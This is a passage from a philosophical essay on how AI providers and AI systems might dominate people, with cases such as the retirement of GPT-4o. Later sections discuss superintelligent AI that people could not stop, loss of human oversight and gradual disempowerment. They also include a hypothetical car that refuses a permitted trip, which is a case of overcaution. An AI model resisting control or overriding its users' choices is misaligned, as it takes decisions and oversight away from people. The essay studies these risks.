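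The offer was coercive for users who couldn't spare €120 a year and whose friends, clubs or customers were on Facebook, but a hard bargain for those who could easily pay or leave. The current version is milder because people can refuse tracking without paying, though it takes them some time. It relies more on defaults and wording than on pressure, so its remaining problems are closer to manipulation.

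In Britain, Meta offers users only two options, personalised advertisements or a subscription at £2.99 a month. The British data protection regulator negotiated that lower price and cautiously welcomed the plan. The Digital Markets Act doesn't apply in Britain, so a user in London has no legal claim to the third option that a user in Dublin has. If the baseline for judging a proposal is what the law provides, nearly the same proposal is a threat in Dublin and an offer in London. People who think everyone is entitled to privacy, whatever the local law, will judge the two proposals alike. On their view, the lower price matters only because it gives more people a reasonable way to refuse.

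### Conditions for using an AI service

AI companies have started to set similar conditions. In August 2025 Anthropic asked people on its consumer plans whether it could train its models on their conversations, and said they would have to answer by an autumn deadline to keep using Claude. The switch allowing training was already set to "on". Agreeing also let Anthropic keep conversations for five years instead of 30 days. Anthropic argued that the data would help make its models safer and more capable. Users could refuse and keep the same service, so this was not coercion, but the preset switch was a nudge in the company's favour.

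OpenAI set a stricter condition in 2025, when it began requiring some business customers to verify their identity with a government document before using certain advanced models through its programming interface. OpenAI said this was meant to prevent misuse. An identity check is relevant to that purpose, and a developer who objects can use another company's model, so this too looks like a hard bargain. Refusing would be harder for a developer who had already built a product around one of those models and would have to rebuild it to leave.

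## How firms that run AI services can dominate their users

A developer tied to one company's AI model in this way depends on the company's decisions, even if the company never threatens anyone or changes its terms. Under Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, that dependence may itself make the developer less free.

### Pettit's theory of freedom

Pettit takes the idea of domination from ancient Rome, where *dominatio* was a master's power over a slave. A free person could make a standard range of choices under the law's protection, whatever anyone else wanted. In the twentieth century, Isaiah Berlin defined the most familiar kind of freedom as acting without obstruction by others. By that definition, a slave whose master leaves him alone seems to be free, which Pettit thinks is plainly wrong.

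Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the modern example of an employer who has the power to fire workers for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. A worker may speak for years without trouble, but Pettit does not count this as freedom, because the worker still needs the employer's permission.

Pettit recognises four kinds of interference: removing an option, replacing it with a different one (often by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Manipulation and coercion both fit this list. One party dominates another in a choice if it can interfere "at will, or more or less at will". *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's image of a person facing several doors. For the person to be free, the doors must be open and there must be "no doorkeeper who can close a door" more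 or less without cost.

Interference that a person controls is different. An alcoholic who asks a friend to lock the drinks cabinet has fewer options that evening, but the friend is carrying out the alcoholic's own wishes.

Pettit also distinguishes dominating a choice from dominating a person. Dominating a person requires power over their basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in their society, such as speaking, moving home and making contracts. In Pettit's view, people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if they aren't protected against every trivial penalty.

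### What an AI provider has power to do

We can break domination into three parts: the user depends on the provider, the provider can interfere with the user's choices, and the user can't control how it does so.

Users depend on AI services to very different degrees. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes could use a cookbook instead. A translator who has spent two years fitting a model into their work would lose much more without it, and so would a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night.

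The capacity to interfere is easier to establish. A provider can change a model, raise its price, restrict its use, or withdraw it. A filter that blocks medical questions removes an option. Raising the price from €20 to €40 a month replaces an option with a more expensive one. If the provider switches users to a cheaper model but keeps the old name on the screen, it replaces an option and misrepresents the new one.

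Users control a company's power over them only if they can make it take account of their interests. A feedback form lets them complain, but the company can ignore it. Contracts and consumer law limit what companies may do, so few have completely uncontrolled power. Within those limits, a company's terms may still let it change the service whenever it likes.

Any test for whether a firm dominates its users has to include how much they depend on it. A bakery can stop making rye bread without asking its customers, but it clearly doesn't dominate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) calls this the problem of "cheap domination": if any possible interference counts, everyone dominates everyone. A class of students could, for example, gang up and chase their professor out of the room. Pettit and Christian List reply that ordinary students don't dominate the professor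 because they aren't organised to act together. That reply doesn't apply to an AI provider or a bakery, because both are organised to act. The difference between them must come from how badly people need what they sell.

### The removal and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from most people's accounts. Willison (2025) noted that there was "no deprecation period at all". Existing GPT-4o chats opened in GPT-5.

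Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) links the reversal to the backlash. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". He also promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

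The restored service differed slightly from the old one. According to Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the head of ChatGPT confirmed in September 2025 that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. In Pettit's terms, OpenAI could replace the option the user had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT 15 days later, on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that its newer models offered more warmth and customisation, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Free users had been unable to choose it since August, so if the figure includes them, it understates the model's popularity among those who could.

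Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but that access is ending too. The Chinese outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) gives 23 October 2026 as the end date for the earliest version. According to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), OpenAI is due to remove GPT-4o from the interface in January 2027.

OpenAI clearly had the capacity to interfere, but it is less clear how much users depended on the model. Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% said that nothing equivalent was available. These percentages are rough, because Wu used a language model to classify the posts and had not finished checking its reliability.

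Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the first nine days of the protest. One user called the model a partner in their creative business and described its sudden loss as a huge blow. Another had a companion called Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Both studies covered only people who joined the campaign, so they show that some users depended heavily on GPT-4o but not how many did.

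OpenAI's customers had influence over the company, as a slave may have with a master who listens to pleas, but they did not control it. OpenAI quickly reversed its decision in August, but Altman left later decisions with the company, and it retired the model in February, when the number of protest posts peaked. Users had no way to enforce the promise of "plenty of notice" or to dispute whether 15 days was plenty. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show longer notice periods for two models it retired later in 2026, 30 days for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. This is an improvement, but OpenAI chose those periods itself too.

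Many users objected to how OpenAI made the decision as well as to losing the model. In Wu's sample, 46% of posts with a specific demand asked the company to explain itself or take responsibility, compared with 42% that asked for access to GPT-4o. Lai found that 52% of posts describing the change in coercive terms, such as "forced" or "imposed", used the language of rights, compared with about 15% of other posts. Only 31 posts used such terms, and people angry enough to use them may be likely to talk about rights anyway. Still, we would expect these complaints if Pettit is right about what people resent.

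OpenAI may also have had good reasons to withdraw the model. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database, mentions eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies contributed to suicides and mental health crises. OpenAI's announcement did not cite the lawsuits. Even if OpenAI's motive was to protect users, Pettit would say that a good reason doesn't remove domination, just as a master's kindness doesn't. A good reason can make a particular act of interference right, but it doesn't give the people affected any say.

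OpenAI did not necessarily dominate everyone who liked GPT-4o. Choosing between chat models is hardly a basic liberty for someone who can do the same work with GPT-5. Pettit's theory fits better for the few who relied on GPT-4o for their income or to cope with depression. For most of the others, OpenAI had uncontrolled power over only one fairly minor choice.

Their position is now a common one. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports users calling the next such transition "painful".

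### Does only the probability of interference matter?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject Pettit's account. They hold that other people reduce someone's freedom by preventing them from acting, and that an unused power to interfere matters only because it makes prevention more likely. On this view, people lose very little freedom to a master who could interfere with them but almost certainly won't.

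Suppose two AI writing services could each help with fiction, medical questions and political satire. Service A bans satire under a rule that its users voted for and can repeal. Service B allows all three, but its owner can ban any of them at will and has a 1% chance of banning each one this year.

Users of A have two options. Users of B have three, each with a 1% chance of being banned, so they can expect to keep 2.97 on average. If the three risks are independent, B's users have a 97% chance of keeping all three options and about a 0.03% chance of keeping fewer than two. On the probability view, B's users are freer than A's, and would remain so until the chance of each ban reached one in three. Pettit would say that B's owner dominates its users in all three choices. A's users have lost an option, but under a rule that they control.

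The probability view is appealing because someone who wants to write satire tonight should choose B. A satirist outvoted by a million other users may also feel that A's rule is much like an owner's decree. Pettit can reply that the satirist had an equal vote and can campaign for repeal, but this gives one person in a million only weak control.

Pettit's best reply is that a simple count of options implies people can make themselves freer by flattering those with power over them. Suppose B's owner dislikes criticism, and users who praise the company reduce the risk of each ban from 10% to 1%. Their expected options then rise from 2.7 to 2.97. Hamilton describes a similar case, in which someone heaps praise on a belligerent spouse to avoid their temper. It seems wrong to say that this person has gained freedom.

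Carter and Kramer can answer that we should count combinations of acts. A user who has to flatter the company can't both criticise it and be reasonably sure of keeping the service. We can explain much of what is bad about flattery by counting that lost combination, without mentioning domination.

How long someone relies on B also matters. If B's owner has a 1% chance each month, instead of once in the year, of permanently banning each use, the expected number of options falls below two after 41 months. So someone building a business on B should worry more than someone using it for an evening. Carter and Kramer can accept this, since it follows from the probabilities.

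But users seldom know the probabilities. B's 1% reflects its owner's current plans, and a new owner might raise it to 50%. The estimate should in principle include the chance of a new owner, but such chances can be hard to calculate. A ChatGPT customer in early August 2025, for example, had no good way to calculate the chance that OpenAI would remove GPT-4o that week. Control over the rules gives people some assurance when they can't calculate the risk, which is a reason to value it even on the probability view.

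The two sides still disagree about a company that will almost certainly never interfere and whose users know it. Pettit has moved closer to his critics on this, allowing in *Domination and Subordination* that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may be enough to stop powerful people using some of their powers. Critics can say that norms protect people by making interference unlikely, so the protection still depends on probability. Pettit could reply that a norm is an outside check, while kindness depends on the powerful person's own will. An AI company's fear of a public backlash would then count as some protection for users, but the good intentions of its current chief executive would not. That distinction is sensible, but public backlash is an unreliable check, since the backlash over GPT-4o worked in August and failed in February.

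### Political speech and essential services

The worry about basic liberties is more serious when a company controls political speech. Aytac argues in *Digital Domination* that social media companies dominate people as citizens, because debate and protest now depend heavily on their platforms. In 2020, for example, Twitter suspended the account of a Boston legal charity, Lawyers for Civil Rights, after it posted support for Black Lives Matter. For Aytac, companies dominate citizens even when moderators decide correctly, because a moderator can interpret a vague rule about hate speech either way and citizens have no control over the choice.

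Aytac also objects to the power to rank posts. People can discuss politics by exchanging reasons, confronting their opponents, or mixing the two. An algorithm that promotes outrage makes it harder to exchange reasons. Aytac would also call it domination if an algorithm promoted only polite discussion, because that would make confrontation harder.

The evidence that companies have power over their users is stronger for moderation than for ranking. A company can undoubtedly suspend an account, but its ability to change how people argue by ranking posts is less certain, since altering feeds for several months had only small effects on hostility between parties. For Pettit, a company can dominate its users without using its power, but it must have that power.

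Aytac argues that platforms may gain power over how ordinary people use their public voice even if, as defenders point out, the platforms gave them that voice. A loan also gives the borrower new options, but the lender may still gain power over how the borrower uses them. The same reasoning applies to GPT-4o, even though nobody could have depended on it if OpenAI had not created it.

Another defence is that democratic states already regulate platforms. Aytac answers that the companies interpret the rules themselves, that penalties for leaving illegal posts up encourage them to remove too much, and that laws change more slowly than software. These are good reasons to think regulation leaves companies considerable discretion, but they don't show that regulation fails to reduce domination.

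Maas (2024), in *Making Sense of Digital Domination*, examines AI systems in healthcare, finance, courts and public administration, services that people need in order to exercise their basic liberties. If an AI system wrongly denies a patient treatment, the patient may be too ill to find a job. People can rarely leave these services. A defendant, for example, can't take their case to a competing court.

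Maas thinks an institution must do more than explain how its system works. He imagines a dictator who tells his subjects exactly when, how and why he will interfere with them. They understand their situation better, but nothing forces him to consider their interests. The Uber drivers who won a right to an explanation were in a somewhat similar position, since knowing why the company deactivated an account doesn't reinstate it. Maas thinks public consultation is also too weak unless the law gives people "participation teeth", meaning formal ways to make developers and institutions act on what the public says.

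Maas doesn't examine a particular hospital or court. Automation might also sometimes reduce domination. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that a fixed program can remove the discretion of a biased or bad-tempered official. A loan applicant might prefer a published formula to a decision that depends on a bank manager's mood. But Sparks and Jayaram accept that this works only if citizens have equal influence over the officials who run the program. Otherwise, whoever sets the formula has the power over the applicant that the branch manager used to have.

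### Many small powers

Most decisions that people leave to software are much less important than medical treatment. The philosopher Tom O'Shea introduced the term micro-domination for arbitrary powers that are individually too minor to contest in court but together have a major effect on someone's life. O'Shea's examples come from disability care, where other people may decide when a resident gets up, eats, uses the toilet or goes outside.

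Danaher's *Algorithmic Micro-Domination* (2018) applies the idea to phones and smart devices. On an ordinary day, his sleep tracker set when he woke, social media selected his news, a fitness app prompted him to run, and a map set his route. Everything goes smoothly as long as the user stays within the limits set by the software. Danaher thinks people discover how much power these systems have only when they go beyond those limits.

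His main example is Janet Vertesi, an expert in big data who tried to hide her pregnancy from online marketers. She estimated that a pregnant woman's marketing data was worth about $1.50, compared with 10 cents for an average person's. She avoided paying by card for baby things, used the anonymous browser Tor, and unfriended an uncle who had mentioned the pregnancy in a private Facebook message. When her husband went to buy enough gift cards to pay for a pushchair, he saw a sign warning that the shop had to report excessive purchases to the authorities.

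Danaher compares Vertesi to a slave who first notices the master's power when he disobeys. The comparison is too strong, because nobody stopped Vertesi from having a private pregnancy and the marketers were not responsible for the sign in the shop. Her experience is better evidence of how hard it is to avoid tracking, and therefore of dependence.

Danaher requires each small power to be a genuine case of domination, which rules out many everyday examples, such as a map's suggestion that a driver can ignore without penalty. The residents in O'Shea's care homes can't ignore their carers so freely, and they depend on the same carers for everything. Someone who relies on one AI assistant for money, diary, shopping and messages is closer to the residents' situation than someone who uses twenty apps from different companies, because one firm holds all the small powers.

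Somebody should still have such powers, because without them some users would be at the mercy of others. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, points out that platforms also shape the power people have over each other. In Meta's virtual world, some users groped other people's avatars, and Meta responded with a personal boundary that stopped avatars from getting that close. AI companies do something similar when they train a model to refuse harmful requests. Both measures protect people by removing options.

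Lazar therefore thinks that this kind of power should be justified rather than abolished. It should serve a good purpose, follow fair procedures and be held by someone with the authority to use it. OpenAI's practice of switching emotional conversations to another model might meet the first condition, if it protected people in distress. It does worse on the second because users who had picked GPT-4o could not refuse the switch. The third is the hardest for any private company to meet, because accepting the terms of service hardly gives the company authority to govern its customers.

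### Whether exit and competition are enough

Some republicans, including the political theorist Robert Taylor, rely heavily on markets to prevent domination. If customers can easily go elsewhere, a company that treats them badly will lose them. This seems right for simple products such as bread, since customers who can easily switch to another bakery don't need a vote in how the first one is run.

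Being able to leave a provider protects users less when switching is expensive. Suppose that moving to another assistant would cost Lena €90 in time and lost records. Her provider could then make its service up to €90 worse for her before she had reason to leave. If moving cost €5, the provider would have much less power over her. Making records easier to transfer would help, but it would reduce only the part of the cost that comes from lost records.

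Aytac thinks being able to leave offers little protection on social media, because a campaigner who moves to a small platform leaves most of the audience behind. Chatbots are different, since Lena's assistant would be just as useful to her if none of her friends had one. She would find it hard to leave because of its memory of her, its links to her accounts and perhaps her attachment to it.

Users' attachment to an AI companion may be the hardest thing to transfer to another service. Few people in Lai's sample talked about moving their companion. Someone who believed that their companion, Rui, existed only in GPT-4o had no other service to move him to. Lai concludes that protest was the only response such users had left.

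The threat to leave also protects some customers better than others. OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to complaints in August 2025, when the change affected everyone at once and some people cancelled their subscriptions. By February, according to the company, nearly all usage had moved to newer models, so it had less to lose. A small group that depends heavily on a service may therefore have the least power over the company that runs it.

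Even in a competitive market, users do not control practices that all the companies share. If every AI provider reserves the right to retire a model at short notice, a customer can choose which provider holds that power but can't avoid it. Competition may lead some companies to promise longer notice, but such a promise protects users only if they can enforce it.

### Domination that no single firm is responsible for

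Nineteenth-century labour republicans made a similar complaint about work. Workers could leave any particular boss, but they had to find another boss because a few people owned the land and tools. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch calls this structural domination. Workers are unfree even before they take a job and come under a particular boss's power.

Some radical republicans make the same argument about digital platforms. Few companies have the data and computing power to build the leading systems, and other businesses and governments come to rely on those that do. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, many European governments built their contact-tracing apps on technology from Apple and Google. Two rival apps may run on the same company's model, so a user who switches between them still depends on that company. People also get used to clicking "accept" and stop seeing that the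 arrangement could be different. On this view, consent and a right to leave are poor remedies because both take the existing system for granted.

The usual reply is that structures make domination possible, but only people and organised groups dominate. The political theorist Frank Lovett imagines an island where a few masters own many slaves. If the masters repent and sail away, the former slaves may still be hungry and poor, but nobody is left to dominate them.

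AI services don't fit Lovett's island very well. If OpenAI closed, most of its customers would sign up with another company on similar terms. Removing one firm would not end their dependence, so the radicals seem right about what sustains it. But the new company could then raise the price or withdraw the model, which supports Lovett's view of who dominates them. Much of the dispute between Lovett and the radicals is about what to call the problem.

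The structural argument adds most when someone must choose a provider but hasn't yet. Suppose a translator can't get work without an AI tool, and all the suppliers offer similar terms. No supplier has power over the translator yet, but the translator can't avoid giving one of them that power. Many people can still do without AI services, but this dependence becomes more common as employers, banks and clinics adopt them.

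As with coercive offers, the translator can blame a supplier for what it did to bring about the situation, such as making records hard to transfer. The rest of the complaint is about how the market works, since people made the market and can change its rules.

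## Whether an AI system can itself dominate people

Pettit and most other republicans hold that only agents can dominate people, whether those agents are individuals or organised groups such as companies. This is because domination, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it, is a complaint against other people, and nobody can sensibly make that complaint about a disease or a storm, even one that keeps them indoors and ruins their plans.

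Suppose Lena's bank lets an AI system decide which accounts to close, and no employee checks its decisions. Lena now depends on the system as she once depended on a manager. The system itself may dominate her if it is more like the manager than like a storm, which can harm people but not dominate them. Otherwise, she can complain only about the bank.

### What agency requires

On the usual republican view, agents can act intentionally on their beliefs and desires. Pettit adds that a dominating agent must know about its power. A man who has inherited Lena's building but hasn't heard the news can't evict her at will, even though he has the legal means. Lena, however, can be dominated without knowing it.

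Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat agency as a matter of degree. They ask how well a system represents its surroundings, pursues goals, predicts the results of its actions, chooses between actions, plans, learns, and does all this without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room counts as a very limited agent. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes a similar set of dimensions, including the ability to act for reasons.

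According to Chai and Railton, in a paper updated in July 2026, people still set most of the goals of AI agents, and the agents are free mainly to choose sub-goals and plans. That doesn't rule out domination, since a prison guard who works towards goals set by other people still has power over prisoners if he decides which of them may exercise.

Discretion therefore matters more than where the goals come from. A program that closes any account that has been overdrawn for ninety days has no discretion, but a system told to reduce the bank's losses has a lot of it, because it could close Lena's account over an overdraft, a change of job or something she asked at midnight.

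It also matters whether the system responds to reasons. If Lena explains that a hospital bill caused her overdraft, the ninety-day program will ignore her, but a language model may change its decision. Philosophers can dispute whether the model has weighed her reason or only reacted to the words. Either way, Lena has an incentive to phrase her message carefully. That caution doesn't by itself show that the model dominates her, since people are also careful around dangerous dogs, which don't dominate them.

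Pettit's knowledge condition is similarly hard to apply. An AI agent's instructions usually list the actions it can take, and the agent uses that list to plan. Some present systems meet the condition if this counts as knowing about their power, but it is unclear whether any do if knowledge requires consciousness.

### The owner, the system or the arrangement

One answer is that an AI system is a tool through which its owner dominates people. Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, distinguishes the people who develop and deploy an AI system from the people it affects. The developers and deployers have uncontrolled power because they make the important decisions, nobody can fully explain the system's outputs, and society gives the people affected few ways to challenge them.

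This answer fits most present cases. In some warehouses, algorithms assign work and cut the hours of workers who miss efficiency targets, or dismiss them. The workers usually can't contest these decisions. But the company chose the software and can change its targets or switch it off, so it is still the company that dominates the workers, using software that costs less than a human supervisor.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz worries that companies could use personal AI advisers to manipulate people. Lang (2025) replies in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* that the paper's proposed design should rule out interference by third parties. Even if that design removed the owner's power over the user, it would leave open whether the adviser itself could dominate the user.

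A second answer is that the system itself can dominate people if it is enough of an agent and nobody can readily overrule it. The bank might own the system but be unable to understand its decisions or run the business without it. The bank and the system could also both dominate Lena, as a plantation's owner and overseer both dominated the slaves.

The third answer is that people can be dominated by an arrangement that no one controls. Suppose every bank refuses Lena because its model treats other banks' refusals as a warning sign. No bank decided to exclude her from banking, and none can end the exclusion alone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly describes gradual loss of control as something that no single agent or event causes. Pettit's side would reply, as it does about markets, that only agents can dominate and that arrangements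 just give them the means. Lena's exclusion is equally serious on either view, but if the reply is right, she is the unlucky victim of a badly designed system and is not being dominated.

### A benevolent AI

No present system has the kind of power needed to test the second answer fully, so philosophers imagine one that does. Suppose a highly capable AI runs a country's hospitals, courts, power stations and welfare payments. It always acts in people's interests, and for thirty years nearly everyone is healthier and richer than before.

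In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) argues that we should not want to be an AI's pets, even if it treats us well. The AI could still interfere in people's lives whenever it chose, and they could not stop it. They would live well only because it chose to let them, so they would be unfree in the same way as a slave with a kind master. Sparrow also expects people to try to please the AI, much as dogs try to please their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it will react.

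People who think only the probability of interference matters will be less troubled, because this AI almost never interferes against anyone's interests. Anyone who accepts Pettit's account needs to show that some feature of the arrangement removes the domination. The main candidates are human control, reliable limits and consent.

An AI might avoid dominating people by carrying out their decisions instead of making its own. Sparrow accepts that AI can often be a useful tool of this kind, but argues that asking people what they want isn't enough. A government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can stop it when they find its reasons unconvincing, and overthrow it as a last resort. A superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any such attempt.

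An off switch would help only if people knew when to use it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that theories of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Parliament can supervise a central bank because its members can follow the bank's reasoning, judge its record and take back its powers. If an AI were far more capable than people, the usual checks would weaken together, because they all depend on people understanding what it is doing. Rost thinks that better institutions could limit the AI's remit and make the system more resilient, but that nobody yet has a theory of how people could avoid domination under a permanent gap in ability.

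Defenders of human control must therefore show that people can detect serious mistakes and stop the AI without its help. They must also show that stopping it would not cause too much harm. If no doctor still knows how to run a hospital without the AI, switching it off may kill patients, and the public's legal right to switch it off will mean little in practice.

Public control of an AI system could also allow domination. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) argues that a people strong enough to resist its government is also strong enough to dominate any individual. A majority that could redirect the AI could use it against a minority, so human control would need to include protection for people who are outvoted.

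Engineers might build an AI so that it can't act against people's interests. Sparrow distinguishes this from an AI that never wants to harm people, which still dominates them because it could harm them if it wanted to. An AI that is unable to harm people might not dominate them, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent.

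Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, is unconvinced by the point about agency. Most people can't genuinely want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. Many philosophers also think that a perfectly good God could not want to do wrong. Pettit has allowed that an internal barrier can reduce domination if it disables someone as a deep-seated neurosis does, though ordinary self-restraint can't.

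An engineer who relies on this reply must show that the limits would hold in unfamiliar situations and that people outside the project could check them. If a company could remove the limits by retraining the AI overnight, people would depend on the company's will instead. But if nobody could change the limits, any mistaken idea they contained of what is good for people would be permanent.

Sparrow concedes that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Agreement can make a difference, as in Pettit's example of an alcoholic who asks a friend to lock the drinks cabinet. But people must be able to refuse. If a country would go bankrupt without the AI, its citizens' agreement would mean as little as the agreement of workers who must find a boss to earn a living.

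Even a free vote would not bind the people who voted no, or children born afterwards, and those who voted yes might later change their minds. Consent would remove the domination only if people could withdraw it, and they can withdraw it only if they can still stop the AI.

Luck instead accepts that the AI would dominate people, but denies that this must be bad. He imagines a future in which humanity, made decadent and fearful by technology, sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its comforts. Luck thinks an AI that can act against human interests and prevents this is clearly better than one that can't and lets it happen. He concludes that we should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stepping in for the right reasons. Parents have this kind of power over children, and most people think they should have it.

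The galactic example shows that freedom from domination isn't the only thing worth having. It gives less support to letting an AI run people's hospitals and courts, because preventing a massacre requires much narrower powers. Parents' power over their children is also different, because parents are preparing their children to do without them. Luck doesn't rely on adults being like children, and isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. Sparrow's case for halting research that might create superintelligence is also incomplete, because it depends on freedom outweighing whatever the AI would provide, which might include cures for most diseases.

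### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control without any single powerful AI, through many ordinary decisions to replace people with machines.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, but not automatically. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so neither can treat everyone badly for long without harming itself. The researchers think we underestimate the influence that comes from being needed, because no society has ever been without it.

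AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A company that keeps people in charge may lose business to faster competitors that don't, so even reluctant managers automate. Workers then lose wages and much of their power as consumers. People also stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up automation.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work. A general strike that halves this part costs the government 40% of its revenue, so it has to negotiate. If AI companies later supply 90% of revenue and people's work only 10%, the same strike costs 5%, and the government can wait for it to end.

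Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to pay less attention to their citizens. Automation would also remove the officials and soldiers whom even dictators have needed, and with them the officials' discretion and the soldiers' ability to refuse to fire on a crowd.

The comparison with oil only partly supports the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still taxes its people's work. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in where the government's money comes from, at least while the government still needs people in other ways.

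Culture could also change if AI systems write, select and recommend most of what people read. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced an erratic character called Sydney. Users and newspapers wrote about it, their words entered the training data of later models, and some models from other companies now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but it shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

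Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The researchers think this could end in human extinction.

It isn't obvious that either outcome would be domination. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what it means for AI to gain power and for people to lose it. People can lose the power to shape their society without anyone gaining power over them. If officials or company owners still controlled the machines, they would dominate people in a familiar way, but with less reason than before to fear them. If nobody controlled the machines, only the third answer, domination by an arrangement, would apply.

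### Would people let it happen?

One objection is that people would notice and resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume too readily that technology determines what society does. They describe feedback that worsens each problem but not feedback that might slow it down, such as organised opposition.

Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Customers who expect a sound bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money. Similarly, fear of AI could produce strikes, new laws or violent conflict long before machines could replace most workers. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the conflict could itself do great harm.

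Kulveit and colleagues consider how people might resist. Voters might try to tax AI companies and protect jobs, but the companies could spend their growing wealth on influencing voters and politicians. Later, automated surveillance and policing could make protest less effective. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. People have the most leverage while institutions still need them, but that is also when the danger is hardest to see.

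Later writers have mostly developed the argument instead of testing it. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* focuses on how dependence on AI becomes established. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a sympathetic review, considers gradual disempowerment a major problem but warns that other AI disasters could come sooner, and finds no good solution. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

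The central step in the argument, that governments and companies will stop needing people, was still a forecast when the argument was made. Labour's share of US national income had stayed at around 60% for more than a century, and consumer spending made up about 70% of the economy. Companies already used algorithms for trading, logistics and product recommendations, and lawyers used AI to draft contracts. These uses show where automated decisions might replace human ones, but not that people are no longer needed.

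### Losing the ability to govern oneself

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that people could lose their autonomy even if AI always served their interests and institutions worked well. As AI gives better advice, people will hand over more decisions, until choosing for themselves seems irrational because it leads to worse results. Institutions will come to prefer the AI's decisions too. With less practice, people will become worse at thinking critically, making decisions and caring for one another.

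This is a different harm from domination. Someone who can no longer weigh up a decision has lost some of the mental abilities that autonomy requires, whether or not anyone has power over them. Krook's forecast also challenges Danaher's view that assistants are useful only to people who already have goals, because an assistant that suggests goals could be useful to someone who has hardly any.

Krook illustrates the argument with self-driving cars, citing insurance data in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. A sensible person might well give up driving because of those figures. Krook then imagines a car that refuses to take its passenger to a best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. The passenger is safer but can no longer decide how much risk the friendship is worth.

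Krook moves too quickly from the first car to the second. Being better at driving doesn't make a car better at judging whether to go to the party, because that depends on what the passenger cares about. People could let the car drive and still choose the destination, as taxi passengers do. Krook also assumes that nothing can compensate for a loss of autonomy. That is plausible for a whole life under someone else's direction, but not for each small decision.

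The evidence so far concerns particular tasks. Krook cites a study in which 23.1% of students said they had ChatGPT draft their assignments, and another that linked such use to procrastination, memory loss and lower grades. That link may exist because struggling students use ChatGPT more. Even if using ChatGPT caused the lower grades, that would not show that anyone had lost the general ability to run their own life.

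If Krook's forecast came true, people would find it much harder to control a powerful AI. Rost worries that AI will become too capable for people to supervise, and under Krook's forecast people would also become less capable of supervising it. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a judge appoints a guardian to make decisions for someone who supposedly can't. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 until 2021, when a court ended it. The court could do this because it was outside the conservatorship and still had the judgement and authority to act, but no such court would exist if all of humanity were in the same position.

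## How these threats differ from interference by states and churches

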